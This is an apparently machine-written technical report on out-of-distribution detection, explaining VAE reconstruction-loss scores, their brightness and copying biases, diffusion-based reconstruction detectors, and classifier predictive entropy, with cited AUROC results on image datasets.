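# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with VAE reconstruction loss or classifier entropy, and why likelihood scores can rank simple datasets as inliers

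## What the detector must decide, and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Statisticians treat the training data as a finite set of draws from a probability distribution, which describes how often each possible input occurs. Inputs from that distribution are called inliers, or in-distribution data, and inputs from any other distribution are called OOD inputs. The task matters because most models return an answer for any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A good system would reject a selfie rather than label it as a dish, as an ordinary classifier would.

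In its strict form, the task gives the detector one input at a time and no OOD examples during training. Some methods judge a batch of inputs together. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, consider this a serious limitation because a deployed system normally needs a decision on each input. The lack of OOD examples is harder to overcome. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues showing that no method can learn from inliers alone to detect every kind of OOD input perfectly. Any detector therefore relies on an assumption, which may be wrong, about how OOD inputs will differ from inliers.

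### Which differences count

An input can be unfamiliar because its class is absent from the training data, which researchers call semantic shift, or because a known class looks different than it did in training, which they call covariate shift. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle class, while a street scene at night is a covariate shift for a system trained only on daylight images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes.

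Most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift. A classifier should recognize a truck in the rain, so flagging every such image would be a nuisance. For that reason, "full-spectrum" benchmarks, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes among its tests, count images with changed appearance as inliers. But Yang and colleagues point to medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want predictions only for scans that closely match the training data. To cover such cases, they define OOD inputs more broadly as those to which the model cannot, or should not, extend its predictions. Whether a rainy truck should count as OOD therefore depends on the application. The standard image comparisons do little to settle this, because two image collections usually differ in color, contrast and texture as well as subject, and a high detection rate doesn't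 show which of these differences the score detected.

The definition has shifted again for models with very broad training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) discusses CLIP, a model trained on a vast collection of images and captions. Almost nothing falls outside that collection, so researchers count an image as OOD for CLIP when it fits none of the class names the user supplies. The older definition still suits a model trained on a single small dataset.

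OOD detection also differs from the search for rare inliers. A handwritten seven with an unusual flourish may be unlike nearly every other digit in a collection and still belong to it. Anomaly and outlier detection look for such points, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding one does not imply that the distribution has changed. Ordinary examples from a different distribution cause more trouble, such as a typical handwritten digit given to a model of clothing.

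Researchers do not consistently keep to this distinction. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, define an OOD sample as one with low density under the training distribution. This definition makes low density the correct criterion, so the only possible source of error is in estimating the density. If OOD instead means "from another distribution", whether low density is a good criterion is an empirical question.

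### Classifiers and autoencoders

The scores come from neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce some measure of error on the training data.

A classifier assigns inputs to one of *K* known classes. For an input *x*, its last layer produces *K* numbers, the logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

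$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so if a classifier for cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane, an example from Li and colleagues, it still divides all the probability between cat and dog. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads the probability, and it is a common OOD score.

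An autoencoder needs no class labels. Its encoder network compresses the input into a short list of numbers called the code, and its decoder network rebuilds the input from the code. The code for a 784-pixel image might have 20 numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which measures the mismatch between the input and its rebuilt copy. Since the code is too short to store every pixel, the two networks have to rely on regularities in the training images, and we hope they will reconstruct images without those regularities poorly.

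A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds probability to this design, and so becomes a generative model, one that describes how the data could have arisen. As Xiao and colleagues set it out, the model supposes that each image begins as a code *z* from a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, which is usually Gaussian (a bell curve in each coordinate). The decoder then turns the code into a distribution over images, $p(x \mid z)$. In their experiments it gives, for every pixel, a probability to each of the 256 possible brightness values. The likelihood of an image under the whole model is an average over all codes:

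$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

Nobody can compute this integral directly when the code has many dimensions. The encoder offers a way round it. For each image it outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, $q(z \mid x)$, which marks out the codes that could plausibly have produced that image. With it one can calculate the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood:

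$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the reconstruction term. To estimate it, one draws a code from the encoder's Gaussian, runs the decoder, and takes the log of the probability the decoder gives to the original pixels. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the encoder's Gaussian matches the prior and grows as the two become more different. Training raises the ELBO over the training set, so it favors accurate reconstructions and penalizes codes that carry a lot of information about the particular image. For a closer estimate of the log-likelihood, researchers draw many codes for the same image and average over them with suitable weights.

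### Models that compute the likelihood exactly

Two other families of generative model avoid the bound. A normalizing flow transforms an image, by steps that one can always undo, into a point *z* with as many coordinates as the image has pixel values. Nothing is compressed or lost. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, give the resulting log-likelihood, in which *f* is the transformation and $p_z$ is normally a standard Gaussian:

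$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second term corrects for stretching. For example, if *x* is a single number between 0 and 0.5 and *f* doubles it, *z* lies between 0 and 1. If *z* has a constant density of 1, the stretching factor of 2 gives *x* a density of 1 × 2 = 2. Glow is the flow that Nalisnick and colleagues study most closely.

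PixelCNN belongs to the autoregressive family, whose members build up an image in a fixed order. The network predicts a distribution for the first pixel value, then for the second given the first, and so on to the last. The product of the probabilities that it gave to the actual values is the likelihood of the image:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The toy flow above has a density of 2, which is impossible for a probability. A density is probability per unit of volume, and it gives a probability only when added up over a region. Nalisnick and colleagues stress that the density at a single point cannot be interpreted as a probability on its own, though they follow custom in calling its logarithm the log-likelihood. A point can have a very high density while the region around it, if small enough, holds almost none of the probability.

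### The argument for flagging low density

The case for using such models as detectors goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because they could not show that a network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were one likely source of error. Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In the version that later work adopted, a second model estimates the density of the training inputs, and the network's prediction is withheld wherever that density is low, because the network has had few examples to learn from there and its predictions deserve little trust.

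Le Lan and Dinh (2020) state the rule formally in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The detector labels an input $x$ an outlier if $p(x) \le \lambda$, where the cut-off $\lambda$ can be chosen so that, for instance, 95% of the distribution's probability lies where $p(x) > \lambda$. Infinitely many other regions also hold 95% of the probability, but *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that the high-density region has the least volume. Keeping the accepted region as small as possible is sensible when we have no idea where OOD inputs will fall.

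Järve and colleagues make that intuition exact. Write $p_{\text{in}}$ for the density of inliers and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best possible ranking of inputs is by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

in the sense that no other ranking catches more OOD inputs for the same number of false alarms. If OOD inputs are uniform, meaning equally dense everywhere, the numerator is a constant, and ranking by *r* is the same as ranking by low inlier density. Under that assumption the density rule is optimal.

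However, the theorem depends heavily on this assumption. A uniform draw from the space of small color images looks like television static, while photographs of house numbers occupy a tiny, highly structured part of that space, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Järve and colleagues conjecture that the inputs can always be transformed to satisfy the assumption, but they leave the proof to later work. Even so, the argument seemed strong enough in practice that Nalisnick and colleagues expected good generative models to give unfamiliar image sets a lower density than familiar ones. They measured the reverse for several pairs of image sets, a failure known as likelihood inversion.

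### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score is the number that a detector gives an input. In this report, a higher score always means a more suspicious input. Reconstruction loss and predictive entropy already fit this convention. For log-likelihood and the classifier's top probability, a higher value means a less suspicious input, so they need a minus sign to serve as scores.

Take a made-up detector that gives five inliers the scores 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.5, and four OOD inputs the scores 2.8, 3.2, 3.9 and 4.4. The threshold is the cut-off above which the detector flags an input; in practice it has to come from inlier scores, since no others are available when one sets it. With a threshold of 3.1:

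- The false-alarm rate, the share of inliers that the detector flags, is 1 in 5, or 20%.
- The detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that it flags, is 3 in 4, or 75%.

Raising the threshold to 3.6 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores above a random inlier. In the example, the OOD input scores higher in 17 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score distinguishes the two groups but ranks them backwards. Multiplying every score in the example by −1, for instance, would give an AUROC of 0.15. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,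 so a value of 0.85 does not show whether any particular threshold will work well.

Many papers orient their scores the other way, so their published figures need careful reading. Yang and colleagues count inliers as the positive class. Under that convention, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. A published value of 30% means a detection rate of 70% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

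Likelihoods of whole images are inconveniently small numbers, so papers usually convert them to bits per dimension. For an image with *d* pixel values,

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log p(x)}{d \,\ln 2}$$

where the logarithm is the natural one. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel and hence 3,072 in all. If a model gives it a probability of $2^{-9216}$, the result is 9,216 / 3,072 = 3 bits per dimension. A model that considered all 256 brightness values equally probable at every pixel would come out at 8. Lower means more likely, which makes bits per dimension a suspicion score as it stands. The division by *d* also hides how large the differences are: an image that comes out one bit per dimension lower than another of this size is $2^{3072}$ times as likely under the model.

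### The image sets

Most experiments draw on the same few image datasets, training on one and taking OOD inputs from another. The usual shorthand is "trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN." Because a model accepts only one image size, researchers pair datasets with equal dimensions or rescale one of them.

| Image set | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in grayscale, 28 by 28 pixels |
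| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, in the same grayscale format as MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, among them frogs, horses, ships and trucks, 32 by 32 pixels |
| SVHN | Color photographs of house numbers taken from street scenes, 32 by 32 pixels |
| CelebA | Color photographs of celebrities' faces |
| Constant images | Artificial images of one flat tone, with no variation from pixel to pixel |
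| Uniform noise | Artificial images in which every pixel value is an independent random draw, all values being equally probable |

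## Scoring an input by how badly a VAE reconstructs it

A detector based on reconstruction loss needs a trained VAE and a way of comparing two images. The procedure is short:

1. Train the VAE on inliers only, and keep some inliers aside for validation.
2. Encode the new input, and take the mean of the encoder's Gaussian as its code or draw one or more codes from it.
3. Decode the code into a rebuilt image.
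4. Compute the mismatch between the input and the rebuilt image. This number is the score.
5. Flag the input if its score exceeds the inlier validation threshold.

Seldon's *Variational Auto-Encoder*, the documentation for a software library's detector, describes much the same routine for images and tabular data. By default the detector averages the error over all pixels, so a small defect in a large image barely raises the score. To catch such defects, users can have it average only the pixels with the largest errors, for instance the top 20%.

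The procedure can fail in two ways. The reconstruction loss may depend on the input's brightness as well as on how accurately the VAE reconstructs it, and the VAE may also reconstruct unfamiliar images well.

### Ways to measure the mismatch

Let $x_i$ be the value of pixel *i*, scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let $\hat{x}_i$ be its value in the rebuilt image. The simplest score is the squared error, $\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$. It is a distance between two images, and one can compute it for any autoencoder, whether or not the model involves probabilities. If the decoder treats each pixel as Gaussian with mean $\hat{x}_i$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, however, the squared error is also part of a likelihood:

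$$-\log p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term is the same for every image of a given size, so this expression ranks images exactly as the squared error does. The variance still matters during training, because it sets how much reconstruction error counts relative to the penalty on the code. Seldon uses a standard deviation of 0.05 by default, which multiplies the squared error by 200. With a standard deviation of 1, the factor would be one half, and storing fine detail in the code would reduce the loss far less.

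Some decoders output a separate variance for each pixel. Errors then count for less where the predicted variance is high, so the score can rank inputs differently than squared error does. An and Cho's reconstruction probability (2015) uses such a decoder and averages $\log p(x \mid z)$ over several codes drawn for the same input. It therefore estimates the ELBO's reconstruction term and, despite its name, is a log density.

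Two further scores come from non-Gaussian decoders. With a Bernoulli decoder, the score is the cross-entropy, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the probability that pixel *i* is white. A categorical decoder gives a probability to each of the 256 brightness values.

| Score | Loss for one pixel | Is it a likelihood term? | Loss for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$ | Yes, up to a scale and a constant, for a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance; otherwise only a distance | 0 at every brightness |
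| Bernoulli cross-entropy | $-x_i \ln \hat{x}_i - (1-x_i)\ln(1-\hat{x}_i)$ | Only if every pixel is exactly black or white | Between 0 and 0.69 nats, depending on brightness |
| 256-way categorical | Minus the log of the probability given to the true value | Yes | 0 if the decoder is certain of the true value |

None of these scores account for how plausible the code is. The negative of the full ELBO adds the penalty, so in principle it could expose an image that the VAE rebuilds well from a strange code. In practice, the reconstruction term can easily outweigh the penalty. In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2022), Chauhan et al. gave a VAE flat images of different brightness and found that its log-likelihood rose and fell almost exactly as the reconstruction term did. Adding the penalty therefore does not fix a flaw in how the reconstruction term treats brightness.

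### What a perfect copy costs under the Bernoulli score

The Bernoulli score has such a flaw. For a pixel of value *x*, the cross-entropy is lowest when the decoder outputs $\hat{x} = x$, and what remains is the binary entropy of the pixel:

$$H(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x)$$

This is 0 nats for a black or white pixel, 0.50 for a pixel of value 0.2, and 0.69 for a mid-gray pixel of value 0.5. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.) For an imperfect copy, the loss splits into two parts:

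$$-x\ln\hat{x} - (1-x)\ln(1-\hat{x}) \;=\; H(x) \;+\; \left[x\ln\frac{x}{\hat{x}} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-\hat{x}}\right]$$

Only the part in brackets measures how far the reconstruction is from the input. $H(x)$ depends only on the input, so it is the same whatever data the VAE was trained on.

If a VAE perfectly reconstructs a 784-pixel garment image that is half black and half mid-gray, the binary cross-entropy is still 392 × 0.693, or about 272 nats. A digit made only of black and white pixels would have the same loss if the decoder missed every pixel by 0.29, more than a quarter of the brightness range. A detector using this loss would therefore rate the badly reconstructed digit and the perfectly reconstructed garment as equally familiar. The squared error would be 0 for the garment and 67 for the digit.

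Researchers commonly use the Bernoulli score for gray images, even though the distribution is defined only for black and white. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020) argue in *Bayesian Autoencoders* that this explains why several earlier papers found autoencoders trained on Fashion-MNIST unable to detect MNIST digits. When they fed digits to such a VAE, it reconstructed them badly, as the method requires, producing images that looked like clothing. The Bernoulli score hardly distinguished these failures from good copies of clothes, but squared error and two other standard measures of image similarity, applied to the same rebuilt images, did. Across both datasets, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.81.

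The continuous Bernoulli, a known correction to the distribution, does not help. It adds a normalizing constant to make the Bernoulli a proper density for gray values, but the likelihood of a perfect reconstruction is still highest for pure black and pure white pixels. The correlation with the share of black pixels was 0.87, slightly worse than before.

Yong and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced the Bernoulli with a Gaussian of variance 1, which amounts to using squared error, or they kept the Bernoulli and used the variance of its log-likelihood as the score. For the variance they needed several estimates per image. With the VAE they drew 100 codes for each input. They also built Bayesian autoencoders, which have a distribution over the network's parameters rather than one fixed setting, and in the simplest version of these they trained five autoencoders from different random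 starts. The reasoning is that the estimates should agree on familiar inputs and scatter on unfamiliar ones, whatever the brightness. Their AUROC values for the VAE were:

| Trained on, tested on | Bernoulli loss | Gaussian loss | Variance of Bernoulli log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.393 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.455 | 0.973 | 0.948 |
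| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.604 | 0.045 | 0.051 |

For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, both remedies work. The result also held for ordinary autoencoders, where changing from Bernoulli to Gaussian loss raised the AUROC from 0.230 to 0.978, so the problem lay in how mismatch was measured and was not specific to VAEs. The perfect Bernoulli score for models trained on digits and tested on clothes is less impressive than it seems. Bernoulli loss is higher for gray clothing than for black-and-white digits even when both are reconstructed equally well, and in this direction that bias happens to produce the correct ranking.

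### Correcting for brightness and contrast

Chauhan and colleagues object to the Gaussian because it gives probability to impossible values, below black and above white. They prefer to keep a distribution suited to pixels and subtract its bias. Their corrected log-likelihood is

$$\log p_c(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x \mid \text{perfect copy})$$

For the Bernoulli, this removes exactly the $H(x)$ terms and leaves the bracketed mismatch from the equation above and the contribution of the code. For the continuous Bernoulli, they find the value for a perfect copy numerically. Neither version requires retraining.

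The categorical decoder also assigns higher likelihoods to very dark and very light pixels, even though a perfect reconstruction would have zero loss at any brightness. In practice, the decoder always spreads some probability over neighboring values. For a mid-gray pixel, it can spread probability over both darker and lighter values, but near black or white there are few or no values on one side, so more of the probability stays close to the true value. To correct for this, Chauhan and colleagues run the training images through the VAE. For each of the 256 pixel values, they average the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct value, then subtract the logarithm of that average from the pixel's log-likelihood.

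Contrast causes a separate bias. The continuous Bernoulli decoder gives better scores to high-contrast images, which have many pixels near the extremes, while the categorical decoder gives better scores to low-contrast images because they are easier to reconstruct. Contrast stretching corrects for this by rescaling each image's pixels so that the 5th percentile of brightness becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1, then clipping values outside that range. This also removes information about contrast, so the detector will have trouble identifying inputs that are unfamiliar because of their contrast.

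With both steps, a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST perfectly separated MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST images. For a VAE trained on CelebA faces, the AUROC rose from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88 across OOD datasets, excluding random noise, which is easy to detect. Most of the gain on photographs depended on contrast stretching. The corrected score needs one pass through the network, which makes it 50 to 100 times faster than likelihood regret, a score that re-optimizes the encoder for every input.

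VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of only 0.37 to 0.66 even after correction, again excluding noise. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the dataset and the way a VAE handles position. A decoder has to reproduce every pixel in its original position, whereas a classifier can recognize a frog anywhere in the frame. As evidence, they trained separate VAEs on airplanes, ships, frogs and deer, and found average gains of 6 to 20 points for the individual categories. They also tested VAEs trained on traffic signs, faces and cars on altered inliers. Shifting the signs by up to 10 pixels, turning the faces upside down, or rotating the cars by 90 degrees consistently lowered the likelihood. The corrected score should therefore suit images with a fixed layout, such as retinal or MRI scans, better than photographs of assorted objects. It may also raise false alarms when a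 camera moves.

### Unfamiliar images that the network copies well

The poor result in the last row of the table above, for training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN, has little to do with the Bernoulli distribution. Switching to squared error made the result much worse, with an AUROC of 0.045, and the variance did no better. Yong and colleagues found that the reconstructed house numbers were close copies of the inputs. They suspect that the network had learned to copy images in general instead of learning what CIFAR-10 photographs have in common. Adding sparsity and other constraints did not prevent this. The variance fails for the same reason, because the estimates hardly differ if every sampled code produces a good copy.

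Under squared error, the VAE trained on SVHN gave the CIFAR-10 image a higher score than the SVHN image in 97% of comparisons, and the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 did so in 95.5%. Swapping the training data barely changed the ranking. In both cases the score reflected how hard an image is to rebuild, and photographs of animals and vehicles are harder than house numbers. Neither the excellent result from training on SVHN nor the terrible result from training on CIFAR-10 is therefore informative about familiarity.

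Graham, Nachev and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary autoencoders in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022). Their autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.994 when trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, and 0.032 with the datasets reversed. They note that autoencoders tend to succeed when the inliers have simpler textures than the OOD images and to fail when the inliers' textures are more complicated.

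Autoencoders can also copy OOD inputs that come from the same dataset as their training data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit and treated the other nine as OOD. With several network designs, some of the other digits had lower reconstruction error than many inliers. A threshold low enough to flag those digits would also flag many inliers.

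Their explanation concerns where inputs land in the space of codes. The decoder can turn any code into an image, including codes far from those of the training data. An unfamiliar digit may happen to lie close to one of the images that the decoder can produce from such a remote code, and the error is then small. The code itself would still look odd, so they measure how far it lies from the training codes with the Mahalanobis distance,

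$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training codes and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The distance counts standard deviations from the mean and allows for codes whose coordinates vary together. The combined score is the sum of the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction loss, each divided by its standard deviation on validation inliers so that neither dominates.

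The combined score usually improved detection. It raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.836 for an autoencoder trained on the digit 8 with a code of 8 numbers, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for one trained on the digit 5 with a code of 2 numbers. It helped very little on color photographs. When Graham and colleagues applied the method with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as OOD data, the pair on which plain autoencoders fail, the AUROC was 0.045.

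In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) fed images of random pixels to MNIST autoencoders. Those with very small codes often returned something resembling a digit, while those with larger codes returned vaguer written characters. Both outputs are very different from the noise, so the reconstruction loss should be high. A mathematical comparison of how the networks respond near each input also indicated that the codes for noise differed from those for real digits, even when the reconstruction looked like a digit. This is consistent with the idea that the code holds evidence missing from the reconstructed image. Noise is an easy test, though, and a method that detects it may still miss house numbers.

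### The size of the code

A smaller code seems the obvious defense against copying, because it leaves room for less detail. If it is too small, however, the network cannot rebuild inliers either, and their errors overlap with those of OOD inputs. Denouden and colleagues varied the code from 2 numbers to 798, roughly the number of pixels in the image. These are some of their AUROC values for two of the digits:

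| Code size | Digit 0, reconstruction loss | Digit 0, combined score | Digit 2, reconstruction loss | Digit 2, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.802 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

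Reconstruction loss works best with a code of 8 numbers for the digit 0 and 4 for the digit 2, and gets worse, though not quite steadily, as the code grows or shrinks from there. The combined score works over a wider range of code sizes, but it also drops sharply when the code is very large. For the digit 1, reconstruction loss alone had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. A 1 is a single stroke, the simplest digit to draw, and a network trained only on 1s evidently reconstructs every other digit worse. Simplicity therefore probably explains this success as much as it explains the failures on photographs.

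The best code size also depends on the OOD data. When Graham and colleagues shrank their autoencoder's code by adding a layer, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST rose from 0.750 to 0.951, near the 0.978 that Yong and colleagues obtained with a code of 20 numbers. The same change reduced the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.753 to 0.664. No setting they tried suited all pairs. In a real application there is no OOD dataset for tuning the code size, and choosing the size that best reconstructs validation inliers would favor larger codes, which bring the autoencoder closer to copying its input.

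One way around the problem is to use a model without a compressed code. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) use a normalizing flow. Its steps are reversible, but numerical rounding leaves a small error when an image is run through them and back. They argue that this error grows for inputs just outside the region where inliers lie, because the flow stretches space very steeply there. To widen the gap between inliers and outliers, they shift the transformed image before reversing the flow, and they shift it more the farther it lies from the typical set, the thin shell that contains nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian. On large photographs they report an average AUROC above 0.95. Without the shift, the score would be only rounding error, and running the same flow at higher numerical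 precision would shrink it for every input.

### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Diffusion models offer another way to control how much of the input reaches the decoder. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. During training, one mixes each image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the noise. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step *t* goes from 0 to 1,000. When it is 0.25, for example, the image has half its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. Starting from pure noise and removing it step by step produces a new image. Starting from a half-noised input produces a reconstruction, in which the network has to fill in whatever the noise destroyed.

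The amount of noise thus serves the same purpose as the code size, but can be varied after training. Graham and colleagues reconstruct each input from 100 noise levels. With a model trained on SVHN, house numbers remained recognizable up to a *t* of 500 or 600, whereas other images began to look unlike their originals once *t* passed 100. Beyond about 700, the output looked more like a fresh sample than a copy, whatever the input.

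They measure each mismatch by squared error and by LPIPS, which compares the internal features that an image classifier computes for the two images. That gives 200 numbers per input. For each, they subtract the mean for validation inliers and divide by the standard deviation, and the average of the results is the score. Across 15 dataset pairs, it beat the strongest rival, a method based on several statistics of a flow model, in 13. The comparison of the two measures is more instructive than the overall ranking (AUROC values):

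| Trained on, tested on | Autoencoder, squared error | Diffusion, one noise level, squared error | Diffusion, 100 levels, squared error | Diffusion, 100 levels, LPIPS | Diffusion, 100 levels, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.027 | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |

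For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using 100 noise levels instead of one barely helps when the measure is squared error, and the ranking stays reversed. Using LPIPS as the measure helps much more. LPIPS uses features that AlexNet learned from a large collection of labeled photographs, so the detector uses information from outside the inlier data. Graham and colleagues did not test an autoencoder with LPIPS, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the diffusion model. The rows with CelebA as OOD data show that LPIPS is not always better than squared error, which is the argument for combining the two.

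The method could not distinguish mirror images of CIFAR-10 and CelebA pictures from the originals (AUROC about 0.50), but this is hardly a fault, since a mirrored face still looks like an ordinary face. It detected upside-down CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.933. On a collection of medical images, where the model trained on one type of scan and had to reject five others, the AUROC was at least 0.993.

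The method's main drawback is speed, since it runs the network 5,050 times for each input even with a fast sampling technique. Using 25 reconstructions instead of 100 reduces this to 1,225 runs and lowers AUROC by only 0.006 on average. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where a warning can take minutes, but not for self-driving cars. *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models* (2023) later applied the approach to three-dimensional scans by running the diffusion model on a compressed version of each scan.

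### Diffusion detectors in 2025 and 2026

Reconstruction was still the usual way to detect OOD inputs with diffusion models in 2025, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), which also describes newer methods that add noise to an input but never reconstruct it. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reduces the computation needed for reconstruction. It concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed record of past decisions and can go wrong when it considers actions absent from that record. Its detector removes the noise in a single step, so each check needs only one run of the network. It flags an action if the reconstruction error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. If the model fits its training examples more closely than new ones, this threshold will flag more inliers than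 the percentile suggests.

Copying is still a problem with diffusion models. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports that they may rebuild OOD inputs at least as accurately as inliers. It adds a second signal, based on how sensitive the network's internal features are during denoising, and finds that this signal stays informative when reconstruction error is misleading. Combining the two improved the average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest competing methods, with much less computation. As with the Mahalanobis distance for autoencoders, the improvement comes from using information inside the network as well as its output.

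Another approach is to hide part of the input so that the network can't simply copy it. In *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection*, Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026) use this to detect counterfeits of the dense black-and-white patterns that manufacturers print on products to prove their origin. Counterfeiters can now estimate the original pattern and reprint it so well that the copy differs only in faint traces left by the printer. The detector receives the printed pattern and its digital template, covers half of the template in a checkerboard arrangement, and has a diffusion model reconstruct it. It then repeats this with the other half covered. Only the covered pixels count toward the error, so copying the visible ones doesn't lower it.

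They trained the model on authentic prints from two industrial printers and tested it on four kinds of counterfeit. The AUROC was 0.975, against 0.962 for the best alternative. They set the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean error of authentic validation prints, without using any counterfeits. At that threshold, the detector accepted 1% of counterfeits. It rejected 18% of authentic prints from one printer and 2% from the other, or 10% overall.

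## Scoring an input by the entropy of a classifier's prediction

A detector based on predictive entropy reconstructs nothing. It needs a classifier trained on labeled inliers, which many applications already have. One runs the input through the network, converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, and calculates

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y=k \mid x)\,\ln p(y=k \mid x)$$

where a class with zero probability contributes nothing. The detector flags the input if $H(x)$ exceeds the inlier validation threshold. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes are equally probable. The three-class prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the first section has an entropy of 0.83 nats, out of a possible 1.10.

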